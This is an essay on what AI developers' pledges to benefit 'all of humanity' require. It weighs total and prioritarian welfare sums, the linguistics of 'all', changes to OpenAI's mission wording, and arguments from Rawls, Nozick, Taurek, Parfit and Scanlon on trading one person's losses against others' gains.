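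They describe several ways this could happen. Engineers could copy a digital mind in moments, run it faster than a brain, and design it to feel intense pleasure without growing bored. It might also need much less energy to stay alive. If the energy that sustains one person for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 months of life instead of one. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a forum post, objects that Shulman and Bostrom conflate a single being that benefits more than any human with a group of beings that outweighs humans through its numbers. The objection matters for the choice of sum because a billion digital minds no happier than the typical human would greatly raise the total over all minds but would hardly change the average.

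Shulman and Bostrom write that, on a simple utilitarian view, we ought to transfer all resources to the super-beneficiaries and let humanity perish once it is no longer useful to them. They don't recommend this, and instead suggest a compromise in which digital minds get 99.99 per cent of resources and humans get 0.01 per cent. In terms of total welfare across all minds, this is almost as good as giving the digital minds everything. They think it might also be at least 90 per cent as good for humans as keeping everything, because digital minds would make the economy so much larger. If the economy grew a millionfold, 0.01 per cent of it would be a hundred times the size of today's entire economy.

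Another way to keep a share for humans is group prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to the welfare of the worse-off group. Suppose digital minds get 1,000 times as much welfare as humans from each unit of resources. If we add the square roots of the two groups' total welfare, rather than the totals themselves, the best division gives humans about 0.1 per cent of resources. If we add the logarithms instead, humans get half, however efficient the digital minds are. Humanity's share therefore depends almost entirely on which function we choose. It also depends on treating humans as a separate group, because if everybody is in one group, maximising any increasing function of total welfare is the same as maximising the total.

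The guest commentary *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, September 2026) argues that total utilitarianism threatens human survival because so many people at AI companies find it convincing. It cites an estimate by the researcher Andrew Critch that about 10 per cent of AI professionals would be comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior. That is one person's guess, and the essay concedes that perhaps none of the influential employees it discusses would endorse extinction. Its more careful claim is that someone who cares about total welfare might accept a risk of extinction for the sake of an enormous number of happy AIs.

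The essay drew replies on a forum for effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. The opening post, *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, attributes the essay to the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks. One commenter replied that effective altruists are almost obsessively worried about human extinction, and that a utilitarian has good reasons to want humans to survive and stay in control, since AIs might have no welfare or might suffer. The same commenter objected that the essay assumes impartiality is wrong because it leads to an unwelcome conclusion, though slave owners would have found impartiality unwelcome too. Another said that wanting a future full of happy AIs is no reason to build a superintelligence now, because if we fail to control its goals, it may not care about anyone's welfare, including its own.

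These replies are reasonable, but most are about what AIs will be like. They don't explain what a utilitarian should do if conscious AIs really could be much happier than humans. The complaint about impartiality does address that question, but the fact that people have wrongly rejected impartiality before doesn't show that they would be wrong to reject it here.

The essay instead recommends Eigenism, the view that each of us should care about others in proportion to how closely we are connected to them. Hendrycks (2026) developed it in *Eigenism*, partly to work out what an AI has reason to care about when people can copy, pause or merge it. Whatever its merits as a guide to private life, it poorly suits a pledge to all of humanity, because a developer that weighted people by connection would put its own employees and their families ahead of strangers abroad. A commenter in the forum discussion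 worried that it could also justify favouring people of one's own sex or nation.

A simpler way to block the essay's conclusion is to add up only the welfare of humans, which is what the missions literally suggest. A blissful AI then adds nothing to the total unless it helps a human, so no number of them could make up for the loss of humanity. But the suffering of AIs also counts for nothing. The total would rise if a company made one person slightly happier by tormenting a billion conscious programs. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether favouring humans over digital minds with equal moral status would resemble racial supremacy, though they also note that governments already favour their own citizens over poorer foreigners. A promise to benefit humans doesn't imply that nobody else matters, any more than a children's charity implies that adults don't, but the developer needs another principle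 for how to treat conscious AIs.

Nozick's problem remains even if the sum counts only humans. If some people get much more welfare than others from the same resources, whether because of temperament or technological enhancement, maximising the human total means favouring those who get more, even if they are already the best off.

### Extra weight for the worse off

The usual remedy is to make a gain count for more when it goes to someone worse off. Philosophers call this view prioritarianism, and economists often express it by replacing each person's welfare w with

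w^(1−e) / (1−e)

and adding up the results. The number e sets how much extra weight the worse off get. When e is 0, the formula gives w itself, so we are back to the plain total. (At e = 1 the formula would divide by zero, and economists use the natural logarithm of w instead.) A small gain to someone at level w counts in proportion to 1/w^e. If e is 2, a small gain to someone at 30 therefore counts four times as much as the same gain to someone at 60.

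O'Keefe's point that money does more for the poor was about how income turns into welfare. In the weighted sum, we have already measured everyone's welfare, and we still give more weight to a unit of welfare when it goes to the worst off.

With e set to 2, the formula becomes −1/w. In the earlier example of a hundred people, each person contributes −1/50 without the technology, for a total of −2. With the bold release, the ninety who gain contribute −1/60 each, or −1.5 in total, and the ten who lose contribute −1/30 each, or about −0.33 in total. The sum is about −1.83, which is higher than −2, so the release is still an improvement.

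The table covers other values of e. Its second column gives the number of people who must rise from 50 to 60 to make up for one person who falls from 50 to 30. The example has nine winners for each loser, so the bold release is an improvement whenever the number needed is below nine. The last column gives the level of welfare that would be exactly as good as the bold release if everybody had it.

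| e | Winners needed for each loser | Is the bold release an improvement? | Equally good level for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | Yes | 57.0 |
| 1 | 2.8 | Yes | 56.0 |
| 2 | 4 | Yes | 54.5 |
| 4 | 8.6 | Yes, narrowly | 50.3 |
| 5 | 13 | No | 47.7 |

The answer changes just above e = 4.1, which is a lot of extra weight, since even at e = 4 a small gain at 30 counts sixteen times as much as one at 60. But much less weight would change the developer's choice if it could instead make the cautious release, which brings everyone to 55. At e = 1 the bold release is still better, since it is as good as 56 for everyone. At e = 2 it is only as good as 54.5 for everyone, so the cautious release is better. Someone who gives moderate priority to the worse off would therefore prefer the bold release to nothing, but the cautious release to the bold one.

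These results depend on where the scale starts. Suppose we added 100 to every score, so that 50, 60 and 30 became 150, 160 and 130. Even at e = 5, the release would then need only about 3.4 winners for each loser, and it would count as an improvement. The formula also works only for a fixed population. When e is above 1, every life contributes a negative number, so adding a person, however happy, would lower the sum.

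Prioritarians also have to answer Harsanyi's theorem. With e = 2, applying the formula to his utilities ranks Ann and Ben sharing at 50 each above the coin toss between 80 and 20, and his conditions rule out that ranking. A prioritarian can reject one of those conditions, or follow Sen and deny that Harsanyi's utilities measure welfare.

As e increases, it takes more and more winners to offset each loser, about 122 at e = 10. In the limit no number of winners is enough, and only the worst-off position counts. Economists call this rule maximin because it maximizes the minimum. By this rule the bold release is worse than no technology, since it lowers the minimum from 50 to 30, and the cautious release is better, since it raises the minimum to 55. In both cases maximin matches the each-person reading, so a developer might hope to keep a promise to everyone by giving enough weight to the worst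 off.

### Why no anonymous rule can promise everyone a gain

Even this rule allows people to lose. Suppose Ann has welfare of 10 and Ben has 20, written (10, 20). Under anonymity, it doesn't matter who has which level, so (20, 10) is exactly as good as (10, 20).

Ann and Ben are both better off in (20.1, 10.1) than in (20, 10), so by the Pareto rule (20.1, 10.1) is better. If (20, 10) is exactly as good as (10, 20), then (20.1, 10.1) must also be better than (10, 20). But Ben loses 9.9, almost half his welfare, in going from (10, 20) to (20.1, 10.1).

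The proof assumes only anonymity, a weak form of the Pareto rule (an outcome is better if every person is better off in it), and the consistency principle that whatever is better than one of two equally good outcomes is also better than the other. We need to be able to say that Ann at 20 is as well off as Ben at 20, but we don't need to add up welfare or compare the size of Ann's gain with the size of Ben's loss.

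The result therefore covers the total, the average and every weighted sum that applies the same formula to everyone. It also covers maximin, since the lowest level rises from 10 to 10.1, even though Ben is now at the bottom. These rules protect whoever ends up worst off without preventing anyone from falling to that position.

With more people, the losers can be a large majority. Suppose a hundred people have welfare levels of 1, 2, 3, up to 100. A technology lifts the person at the bottom to the top and moves everybody else down one place, then adds 0.1 to every level. The new levels run from 1.1 to 100.1, so any rule that meets the three assumptions must rank the change as an improvement, even though ninety-nine people lose 0.9 each and one gains 99.1.

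Real technologies rarely rearrange people so neatly, but they do change who is better off than whom, for instance when demand for one skill collapses and demand for another grows. A promise to each person has to hold however the technology rearranges them.

The proof shows that a developer can't promise that each person will gain and also adopt anonymity, together with the other two assumptions, as its whole test of success, even though anonymity looked like a natural way to express "all". To check the promise, the developer has to know how well off each person would have been without the technology. A move to (20.1, 10.1) keeps the promise if it starts from (20, 10) but breaks it if it starts from (10, 20), because the second person then loses. Anonymity requires the developer to judge both moves the same way.

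A developer could still use a sum for part of the decision. It could first rule out every release that leaves anyone no better off, then choose the remaining release with the highest total. In the example of the hundred people, it would choose the cautious release, but only because the first step ruled out the bold release for leaving the ten no better off.

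## What the word "all" adds to the sentence

Whether OpenAI has promised that each person will gain depends partly on what "all" means in ordinary English. Linguistic research on the word supports the each-person reading, though less strongly than a literal-minded reader might expect.

### Is "benefit" a claim about each person?

Linguists call a predicate distributive when it applies to each member of a group, and collective when it applies to the group as a whole. "Tall" is distributive in "the players are tall", which means that each player is tall, while "large" is collective in "the team is large", which doesn't imply that any player is large.

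Champollion's *Distributivity, collectivity, and cumulativity* gives a test for whether a predicate is distributive. The test compares a sentence about three people with the same sentence plus "each". The predicate is distributive if both sentences make sense and each follows from the other. "Three people slept" passes, because it means the same as "three people each slept". "Three people met" fails, because "three people each met" doesn't make sense. "Three people built a raft" also fails, because they may have built one raft between them.

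In the developers' pledges, "all of humanity" is the object of "benefit", so the test has to be applied to the verb's object. Champollion notes that "kill" is distributive about its victims but not about its killers. If six police officers killed Bonnie and Clyde, it follows that they killed Bonnie, but not that any particular officer killed them both.

"Benefit" works in much the same way. "The drug benefited Ann and Ben" implies that it benefited Ben, and a speaker who adds "but it did nothing for Ben" seems to retract part of the claim. Extra words can make the meaning collective, as in "the rule benefited the players as a team", which could be true even if one player lost his place because of the rule. Without such words, the sentence is true only if each person mentioned gains. If a company promised to benefit "all people", the aggregate reading would be hard to defend.

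### How "all" shuts out exceptions

Plural nouns leave room for exceptions that "all" excludes. Lasersohn (1999), in *Pragmatic Halos*, points out that we can naturally say "the townspeople are asleep" when one or two of them are awake. He thinks the sentence is false in that case, but close enough to the truth for most purposes. He argues that it doesn't mean "nearly all the townspeople are asleep", because "although the townspeople are asleep, some of them are awake" is a contradiction. Adding "all" doesn't change what would make the sentence true, but it requires the speaker to stay closer to the truth, as "exactly" does in "exactly three o'clock".

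Which exceptions we can ignore depends on why we are asking. Lasersohn imagines people waiting to attack a town once everyone is asleep. They can ignore a few insomniacs puttering around their houses, but not sentries. In the example of the hundred people, ten fell from 50 to 30. If we want to know whether the technology harmed anybody, we can't ignore those ten, even when the sentence doesn't contain "all".

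*Interpreting plural predication* (Križ and Spector, 2020) describes a student, Mary, who has a list of books to read for an exam, one of which would hardly help her. If she skips only that one, we can say that she read the books on her list, but not that she read all of them. Similarly, "Mary didn't read the books" suggests that she read none, or almost none, while "Mary didn't read all the books" is true if she skipped even one. Križ argues in *Musings on Homogeneity and Non-Maximality* that if somebody has read half the books, neither "he read the books" nor "he didn't read the books" is true.

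The word "all" makes it easier for a critic to show that a company has broken its promise. If the company promised to benefit people, a critic who says it didn't has to show that it helped hardly anyone, and there is a wide middle range in which neither the company nor the critic is right. If the company promised to benefit all people, the critic needs to find only one person who missed out.

Linguists disagree about how "all" has this effect. *On the Meaning of "all" and "whole"* (Sæbø 2024) reviews Christine Brisson's theory, in which context determines how we divide up a group before we check its parts. The division may leave some members out, but "all" requires one that includes everybody. Sæbø himself thinks that "all" brings to mind the fractions a speaker could have used. If nine-tenths of the staff have left, "the staff have left" may be close enough, but "all of the staff have left"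 is not, because the speaker could just as easily have said "nine-tenths". The same share gained in the example of the hundred people.

Even "all" allows minor exceptions. We can say that someone arrived at "exactly three o'clock" if they were a few milliseconds late, and Lasersohn treats "all" the same way. This partly answers the objection that a promise to everybody gives everybody a veto. A company could reasonably claim to have kept such a promise if a handful of people ended up very slightly worse off, but not if they suffered large losses.

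Ordinary listeners can be much more tolerant of exceptions to "all" than the theories suggest. *Do all ducks lay eggs?* found that adults often judged "all ducks lay eggs" to be true although they knew that only females lay. Some did so moments after judging that male ducks don't lay eggs. Khemlani, Leslie and colleagues found in *Do ducks lay eggs?* that people accepted the sentence less often with "all" than without it, so the word did have some effect. People may likewise hear "AI benefits all of humanity" as a remark about what AI is generally like. The claim would still be false if some people didn't benefit, and a company making a promise can't rely on listeners to overlook the exceptions.

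### When "all" describes a group

There is also evidence against the each-person reading. "All the students gathered" is good English, although no student can gather alone. In an example Lasersohn borrows from the logician Godehard Link, "all the children built the raft" can describe a single raft that the children built together, whereas "every child built the raft" credits each child with building it. So "all", unlike "each" and "every", doesn't always make a claim about each member.

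But "all" doesn't combine with every collective predicate. According to *Atoms and Sets*, the linguist David Dowty distinguished predicates that combine with "all", such as "meet" and "gather", from those that don't, such as "be numerous" and "be a good team". "All the students are numerous" is ungrammatical. As *Todo in Brazilian Portuguese* explains, Link and Dowty both took "all" to mean that something is true of each member, but they disagreed about why it can still combine with "gather". Dowty's explanation was that each student has to go where the others are for the students to gather, whereas no particular student has to do anything for them to be numerous.

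If Dowty is right, someone who reads "benefits all of humanity" collectively must still say what the phrase requires for each person. A utilitarian could answer that each person's welfare is included in the sum. This is a weak answer because it describes what the person calculating the sum does, and doesn't require anything to happen to the people included.

Sæbø quotes a German sentence that helps the utilitarian more. It describes a collection of stone slabs, and he translates it as "All the slabs weigh about the same as 3,5 m iPads." No single slab weighs nearly that much. The sentence gives their combined weight, so "all" can introduce a sum. But this reading is possible because "weigh" comes with an amount, which readers can take as a total. The closest equivalent for a developer would be "AI will earn all of humanity ten trillion dollars", where a total is also the natural meaning.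 "Benefits all of humanity" gives readers no amount that they could read this way.

### One noun for eight billion people

A more serious difficulty is that "humanity" is a singular noun. "The treaty benefited the country" can be true even if the treaty ruined the fishing towns, because a country can gain security or national income while some of its people lose. Similarly, it makes sense to say "AI benefited humanity, although some people lost by it."

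Adding "all of" draws attention to the parts of a whole. That is why "The treaty benefited all of the country, although it ruined the fishing towns" sounds like a contradiction. But we most naturally think of a country's parts as its regions, and a treaty could benefit every region and still bankrupt a few people in each.

With other singular nouns, we take "all" to be about individuals. "All of the staff had left" is about people, since a staff has no parts except the people in it and the groups they form. "Humanity" seems closer to "staff" than to "country", but people also divide humanity into nations, classes and generations. In Champollion's theory, as Sæbø describes it, "all" requires the claim to be true of small parts of the group, and the context determines how small. These parts need not be individuals, since "All the women surrounded him" can be true even though no woman can surround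 anybody by herself.

This allows a reading in between the other two, on which each group has to gain. Suppose the hundred people live in ten villages of ten, and each village contains one of the people who lose. In every village nine people gain 10 each and one loses 20, so the village's total rises by 70. The technology has benefited every village, although it has left ten people worse off. If all ten losers live in the same village, that village's total falls by 200, so the technology hasn't benefited every village. A developer following this reading couldn't sacrifice a region or an occupation to raise the total, but it could still sacrifice individuals.

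The wording is therefore evidence against the view that only humanity's total welfare matters. It is weaker evidence that every person must gain, because the pledge refers to humanity and does not specify which parts of it we should check for gains.

### From "humanity as a whole" to "all of humanity"

OpenAI once used a phrase that referred much more clearly to total human welfare. As a nonprofit, it had to describe its mission or main activities in its annual tax return. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) collects the descriptions for 2016 to 2024.

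| Tax year | Who benefits | How the benefits should spread |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–2019 | "humanity as a whole" | "as widely and evenly distributed as possible" |
| 2020–2023 | "humanity" | "as widely and evenly distributed as possible" |
| 2024 | "all of humanity" | No statement |

"As a whole" suggests judging humanity as a single thing, while "all of" draws attention to its parts. The change in wording might mean that OpenAI began with the aggregate reading and later adopted something closer to the each-person reading.

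The dates don't support this. OpenAI's Charter already had "all of humanity" in 2018, so for six tax years the company used one wording in its Charter and another in its returns. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) also quotes the company's own explanation of the rewording, which was that the words and approach had "changed to serve the same goal—benefiting humanity." That would be an odd explanation if the company thought that benefiting all of humanity was a different goal from benefiting humanity.

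The 2024 edit that added "all" also removed the phrase about wide and even distribution, which was the return's only description of how benefits should spread. Anyone who reads "all" as a sign of greater concern for each person has to explain why OpenAI dropped that phrase at the same time. The edit may simply have replaced a long description with the short one the company already used elsewhere.

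Gioino's article is mainly about the loss of another word, "safely", in the same edit. Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, told readers that the changes showed OpenAI putting profits ahead of safety. But OpenAI still discusses safety when it describes its mission online. Neither change is strong evidence of what the company's leaders wanted. Drafts, board minutes or testimony about why they chose the wording would be much better.

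The wording can matter whatever the motive. Willison notes that the US tax authority can use the mission statement in the return to judge whether an organisation is sticking to it and deserves its tax exemption. Ebrahim made a similar point about safety: it is hard to hold a board accountable for something its mission doesn't mention. For the same reason, critics can more easily ask OpenAI to account for the people its technology leaves out now that "all" has replaced "humanity as a whole" in the return.

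### OpenAI's wording in 2026

Two longer statements from 2026 give a better idea of how OpenAI's leaders think about benefit. Altman's April essay covers the company's principles, and *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), from June, sets out a plan for the company. Both contain phrases about the overall result, how many people gain, and each person.

| | Altman, April | Altman and Pachocki, June |
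|---|---|---|
| Overall result | "beneficial on the whole"; "society as a whole" | Rises in average lifespan and average income |
| How many people | "as many people as possible"; "most people" | "the many"; "as widely as possible" |
| Each person | "everyone can have an excellent life"; "quality-of-life for everyone" | "everyone on Earth a personal AGI"; "every person and organization" |

Most of the phrases in the bottom row are about what people will be able to do or have. The June text, for example, says that everyone should have "an opportunity for a meaningful share" of the prosperity AI creates, and someone can have an opportunity without getting the share. The clearest exception is in the April text, where Altman expects that people with easy-to-use AI will "massively improve quality-of-life for everyone". That is about how well each person lives, but it is a prediction about what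 people will do with AI and doesn't commit OpenAI to any result.

In another sentence from April, Altman writes that AI can "empower everyone" to achieve their goals and that "society as a whole will benefit from this". He describes the power as going to each person and the benefit as going to society, which would be a strange way to promise each person a benefit.

The June plan ends by hoping for more productivity and economic opportunity "for the many", and says that OpenAI will then have achieved its mission to benefit all of humanity. Strictly speaking, "the many" is not the same as "all". But the danger that mostly concerns the plan is a future in which a few companies, governments or individuals hold most of the power, and it contrasts the many with those few. The difference between most people and everybody may not have seemed important in that context.

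They also use averages as evidence. To show what a new technology can do, they describe electricity reaching a rural American town in the 1920s, and admit that many of its benefits "reached people unevenly". They then report that by the end of the century average lifespan had risen by about 23 years and average income, after inflation, by about 50 per cent. They partly credit electrification and related technology for these gains.

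These are impressive gains, but they need not have reached everyone. Suppose that out of a hundred babies, thirty would once have died at birth and now live to 70. The average lifespan rises by 21 years, which is very good news, but the other seventy live exactly as long as before. This evidence fits the aggregate reading, even though it is used to support a mission about all of humanity.

### As many people as possible

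The phrases in the middle row of the table suggest another reading of the pledge, the headcount reading, under which a developer should benefit as many people as it can. Altman's phrase "as many people as possible" also appears in the Shared Benefit Principle, one of the Asilomar Principles that O'Keefe wanted AI organisations to honour.

The headcount reading requires a developer to benefit everybody when that is possible. In the example of the hundred people, it favours the cautious release, which benefits all hundred, over the bold one, which benefits ninety. It differs from the each-person reading when no option benefits everyone. The developer then cannot keep a promise to benefit each person, but can still keep a promise to benefit as many people as possible.

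But the headcount reading doesn't account for how much people gain or lose. Suppose we replace the cautious release with one that raises ninety-nine people from 50 to 51 and lowers one person from 50 to zero. This release benefits more people than the bold one, so it is better on the headcount reading. Yet it brings the total to only 5,049, compared with 5,700 for the bold release, and one person loses everything for the sake of very small gains to the others.

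Conn (2018) asked researchers about the Asilomar principle in *AI Should Provide a Shared Benefit for as Many People as Possible*, and the philosopher Patrick Lin objected that it assumes a consequentialist approach to ethics, which judges acts by their results. He worried that this approach could permit severe harm to a small group if overall happiness rose. His objection fits a rule about total welfare better than a rule about how many people benefit, but the second rule may be even more permissive. It allows such harm even when overall happiness falls, as long as enough people gain a little.

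Roman Yampolskiy, an AI researcher, endorsed the same principle in terms much closer to the each-person reading, saying that AI should benefit "all of humanity, making all of us wealthier and healthier." Susan Craw, another researcher, agreed with the principle but applied it to AI technologies taken together, so that no particular technology had to help lots of people. On her view, an illustrator who lost work to an image generator might still benefit from AI if another system found a treatment for her illness. This makes a promise to everyone easier to keep but harder to check, because nobody can tell from one product whether it has failed.

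### Open to everyone, useful to some

A gift to the whole world may not benefit every person in it. In Cullen O'Keefe's vaccine example, anyone may use the published formula, but somebody still has to manufacture the vaccine and deliver it. Suppose everyone in a town of 1,000 has access to the formula, but only 900 live near a clinic that stocks the vaccine. If 800 people take it and eight of them would otherwise have caught the disease, it prevents illness in only those eight.

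Some of the other 792 may have been at real risk of catching the disease, and lowering that risk may itself count as a gain. But O'Keefe had in mind people who would never have suffered from the disease because of where they live or the medical care they already have. The vaccine doesn't reduce their risk, so they could gain peace of mind at most.

People can also benefit from something they have no access to. A baby who is too young for a vaccine is safer if the rest of the family has had it. A patient whose doctor uses AI to catch a tumour early benefits from it without using it. So access for all and benefit to all are different goals, and a company could achieve either without the other.

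In its public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) cites figures about access as evidence that it takes its mission seriously. It says that its user base reflects its commitment to making its technology "freely and safely accessible". As many women as men use its tools, and more of its users earn under $100,000 than over it. These figures show that OpenAI's users aren't only rich men. They don't show how many users are better off, and they leave out everyone who doesn't use the tools.

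If everyone uses a tool to compete for the same thing, it may not help any of them. Suppose a hundred people apply for one job and all of them use a free chatbot to improve their applications. Still, only one person gets the job. Giving everyone access has made no difference unless the better applications help the employer choose or the chatbot saves the applicants time.

Promising access still has some merit. A company can decide whether its product is free, but it can't make people use it or ensure that it improves their lives if they do. People may also have good reasons not to use it, and a company that offers access leaves that choice to them. The June plan takes this approach when it says that a personal AGI would let people benefit "in whatever way they choose".

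The Commission to Advise OpenAI's Nonprofit (2025), whose advice OpenAI had requested, consulted more than 500 people and 100 organisations. It told the board that "all" too often ends up meaning "some", and that fairness has to go "beyond access to tools" and give more people a voice in what AI is for. Having a voice is also different from having a better life, but it could help people whom access doesn't help at all, such as a translator who has lost her clients to a free chatbot that she can use as easily as they can.

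## The objection that losses to one person are not repaid by gains to others

Suppose the translator who lost her clients to a free chatbot complains to the company that made it. A spokesman replies that millions of people can now follow a foreign news report or talk to a doctor abroad, and that together they have gained far more than she has lost. She could accept all of this and still object that none of those gains came to her.

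Philosophers call the fact behind her question the separateness of persons. Critics of the aggregate reading base their main moral argument on it. That argument would apply to a pledge in any wording, unlike an argument from the grammar of "all".

### From one life to many lives

A person with toothache may sensibly accept an hour of pain at the dentist to avoid weeks of it. The political philosopher John Rawls thought that utilitarians applied this way of choosing to a whole society. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), as quoted in University of Notre Dame teaching material, he describes this as "conflating all persons into one" and concludes that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons."

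If Ann has a painful hour of dental work and Ben gets the weeks of relief, Ann gets nothing in return for her pain. Robert Nozick made a similar point in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He argued that society consists only of separate people and is not a larger being that accepts a loss in one place for its own good in another. Anyone who sacrifices one person for the rest is therefore using her for their benefit. Nozick concluded that there are limits on what we may do to a person without her consent, even when others would gain a great deal.

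The phrase caught on so widely that by 1999 the philosopher William Shaw thought it had become "a virtual mantra", in a passage reproduced in the quotation collection *separateness of persons*. The argument behind it is easier to assess in steps:

1. Within one life, a larger gain can justify a loss, because it compensates the person who bears the loss.
2. When Ann loses and Ben gains, Ben's gain does not compensate Ann.
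3. A gain can justify a loss only if it compensates the person who bears the loss.
4. So Ben's gain cannot justify Ann's loss, however large it is.

Utilitarians reject step 3. They agree that nobody has compensated Ann, but they think Ben's gain counts because it is good for Ben, even if it does nothing for her. Most other people would also reject step 3 as it stands, since it would forbid taxing a millionaire a few dollars to save a stranger's child.

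Thomas Nagel suggested a more modest principle in a 1979 essay on equality, that we should compare people two at a time and give priority to whoever has more at stake. Ben's gain can then justify Ann's loss if he has more at stake, but small gains to many people can't be added together to outweigh her large loss.

In the example of the hundred people, each of the ten losers would lose 20 from the bold release and each of the ninety winners would gain only 10, so Nagel's principle rules it out, although the total rises. But if the release raised the ninety from 50 to 80, each of them would gain 30, and the principle would allow it even though the other ten would still lose 20 each. The principle stops a developer from imposing large losses on some people for the sake of small gains to others, but it still allows some people to lose.

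Comparing people in pairs can also lead in a circle. *Counting the Numbers Fairly* (2012) considers three people, Tom, Dick and Harriet, with welfare levels of 1, 2 and 3, and an alternative in which they have 3, 1 and 2. An impartial observer would naturally call these equally good. But Tom gains 2 from the change, while Dick and Harriet lose only 1 each, so Tom has the most at stake and the alternative wins. In a third possibility, they have 2, 3 and 1. Dick gains 2 from moving to it and the others lose 1 each, so it beats the second. Harriet would then gain 2 from going back to the first, and the others would lose 1 each, so the first beats the third and the ranking is circular.

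### Worse for whom?

Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, refused to add up different people's losses even when they were equal. He imagined owning a small supply of a life-saving drug, all of which David needs, while five other people need only a fifth each. Most people would save the five because they think five deaths are worse than one. Taurek imagined David asking, "Worse for whom?" The deaths of the five would be worse for each of them, but David's own death would be worse for him. Taurek could find no other sense in which David ought to accept that five deaths are worse.

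If the drug belonged to David, Taurek thought, he could keep it without wronging anyone. Taurek inferred that another owner who liked David could also give it to him. He thought an owner with no favourites should toss a coin, so that each of the six has an even chance of surviving, and he would still toss a coin with fifty people on one side. Sanders (1988), in *Why the numbers should sometimes count*, rejected this conclusion and tested it on a choice between saving one person and saving ten billion, where Taurek's reasoning still leads to a coin toss.

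Taurek went this far because he cared about people differently from objects. If a fire threatened six equally valuable objects, he would save five rather than one, because five are worth more to him. With people, he cared about how much each person's loss meant to that person, and David would lose as much by dying as any of the others would. Similarly, if many people each have a minor headache, none of them has a migraine.

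This view helps the losers less than it appears to. If the number of people harmed doesn't matter, a technology that ruins a million lives is no worse than one that ruins a single life to the same degree. Each of the million could complain, but none could say that the developer should have been more careful because so many people would be harmed.

Taurek also discusses a Coast Guard captain who must choose between rescuing a large group at the north end of a volcanic island and a few people at the south end. He allows that the captain may have a duty to go north. The islanders own the ship together, and if none of them knows where they will be when the volcano erupts, they can all agree in advance to a policy that gives each of them the best chance of rescue. Each person's prospects then justify the duty, without any need to add up lives. But if a few people live permanently in the south,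 they know that the policy favours others and have no such reason to agree to it.

### Why more might count for more

A year later, Derek Parfit replied in *Innumerate Ethics* (1978). He began with Taurek's move from what David may do to what anybody may do. Most of us think a man may save his own arm rather than a stranger's life. It doesn't follow that a bystander, who could save either without any loss to herself, may save the man's arm and let the stranger die. The man has a special permission to favour himself, which the bystander lacks because the arm isn't hers. David's right to keep his drug is therefore little guide to what an impartial owner should do.

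Parfit then questioned the claim that suffering doesn't add up across people. If one woman has fifty headaches, we understand that she suffers more in total than she would from one. Parfit saw no reason why the idea of a total should stop making sense when fifty women have one headache each. If a sum of suffering has to be felt by one person, he asked, why not also at one time? If it had to be felt at one time, a year of pain would contain no more suffering than its worst moment.

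He also denied that someone who saves the larger group shows less concern for the person left behind. He argued that the larger group counts for more because each person counts equally.

Parfit argues convincingly that we can add up harms to different people. But the translator already accepted that others had gained more than she had lost. She asked whether their gains justified her loss, and Parfit leaves room to say that they did not. He suggests that we could think we ought to prevent one great harm rather than many small ones without thinking the great harm is the worse outcome. The urgency of a person's claim, he writes, need not match the badness of what happens. On this view, a developer could be wrong to release a technology even if it made the world better on balance.

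Another reply addresses the charge that utilitarians treat people as interchangeable. Ikeda (2010), in a Japanese paper on Rawls's criticism of utilitarianism, explains the charge by picturing people as containers that an imaginary administrator fills with pleasant experiences. If only the contents mattered, it would make no difference which container held them. Richard Yetter Chappell argues in *Value Receptacles* (2015) that a utilitarian can care about each person separately and still trade off one person's good against another's.

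Someone who swaps one ten-dollar note for two has nothing to regret, but a father who can rescue either one of his children or the other two from a fire may well save the two and still mourn the third, whom they do not replace. He chose by number without thinking of his children as containers for welfare. This is a good answer to the accusation that utilitarians have the wrong attitude to people. But it shows the translator only that the company can sincerely regret her loss, and she may have wanted a different decision.

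### The man in the transmitter room

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed a theory that gives her complaint more weight. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People may object to a principle only on their own behalf, so a person with a minor complaint can't strengthen it by pointing out that a million others have the same one.

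His best-known example is about a television station. Bertram (2006), in *Philosophers and the World Cup*, quotes it in full. Equipment has fallen on the arm of a man called Jones in the transmitter room, and he is getting extremely painful electric shocks. His colleagues can free him only by turning off the transmitter for fifteen minutes. A World Cup match is on, with an hour still to go, and his injury won't get worse if they wait. Scanlon thinks they should rescue him immediately. (Bertram, writing during the 2006 tournament, joked that this fails as an appeal to common moral convictions.)

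Jones can object to an hour of agony, while each viewer can object only to missing fifteen minutes of football, which is far less serious. No one has an objection that combines all the viewers' losses. For a utilitarian, though, if each viewer's disappointment counts for anything, a large enough audience must justify leaving Jones in agony.

Popular software creates sums of the same kind. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. Suppose an update saves each of them one minute in total and also causes one death. The minutes add up to about 2,280 years. If the person who died would have lived another forty years, the users have together saved about 57 times as much time as she lost.

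Saving a minute doesn't give users an extra minute of life, because they would have been alive during it anyway. But forty years contain about 1.26 billion seconds, so the gains still exceed the loss if the saved minute is worth slightly more to each user than one extra second of life. On the aggregate reading, the update would then help the company keep its pledge, but most people would find it appalling to tell the dead woman's family that.

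A utilitarian might try to avoid this result by treating one minute as too little to matter, but a company makes many updates, and the minutes add up. Parfit mentions the idea that pains below some threshold have no moral significance, so that no number of them could add up to anything that does. If the same rule applied to minutes saved, and 10,000 updates each saved every user a minute, every user would gain almost a week and the rule would count none of that time.

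Neither Rawls nor Scanlon objects to adding up the minutes that one person saves. Someone who saves a minute every day for fifty years saves about 300 hours, or nearly thirteen days. If people use a technology for decades, we should compare the death with those thirteen days, which are a much larger benefit than a single minute but still far smaller than forty years of life.

### From headaches to a death

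Alastair Norcross argued in *Comparing Harms: Headaches and Human Lives* (1997) that preventing enough headaches can be more important than preventing one death. He also argued that people who reject this uncomfortable conclusion have difficulty explaining where the reasoning goes wrong.

The difficulty comes from a chain of small steps. It seems worse for ten people to be completely paralysed than for one person to die, and worse again for a hundred people to suffer something slightly milder than paralysis, and so on down to headaches. If each outcome is worse than the one before it, and "worse than" carries over from one step to the next, the headaches at the end are worse than the death. To avoid this conclusion, a critic must either find a step at which no number of slightly milder harms could outweigh a single harm from the step before, or deny that "worse than" carries over in this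 way.

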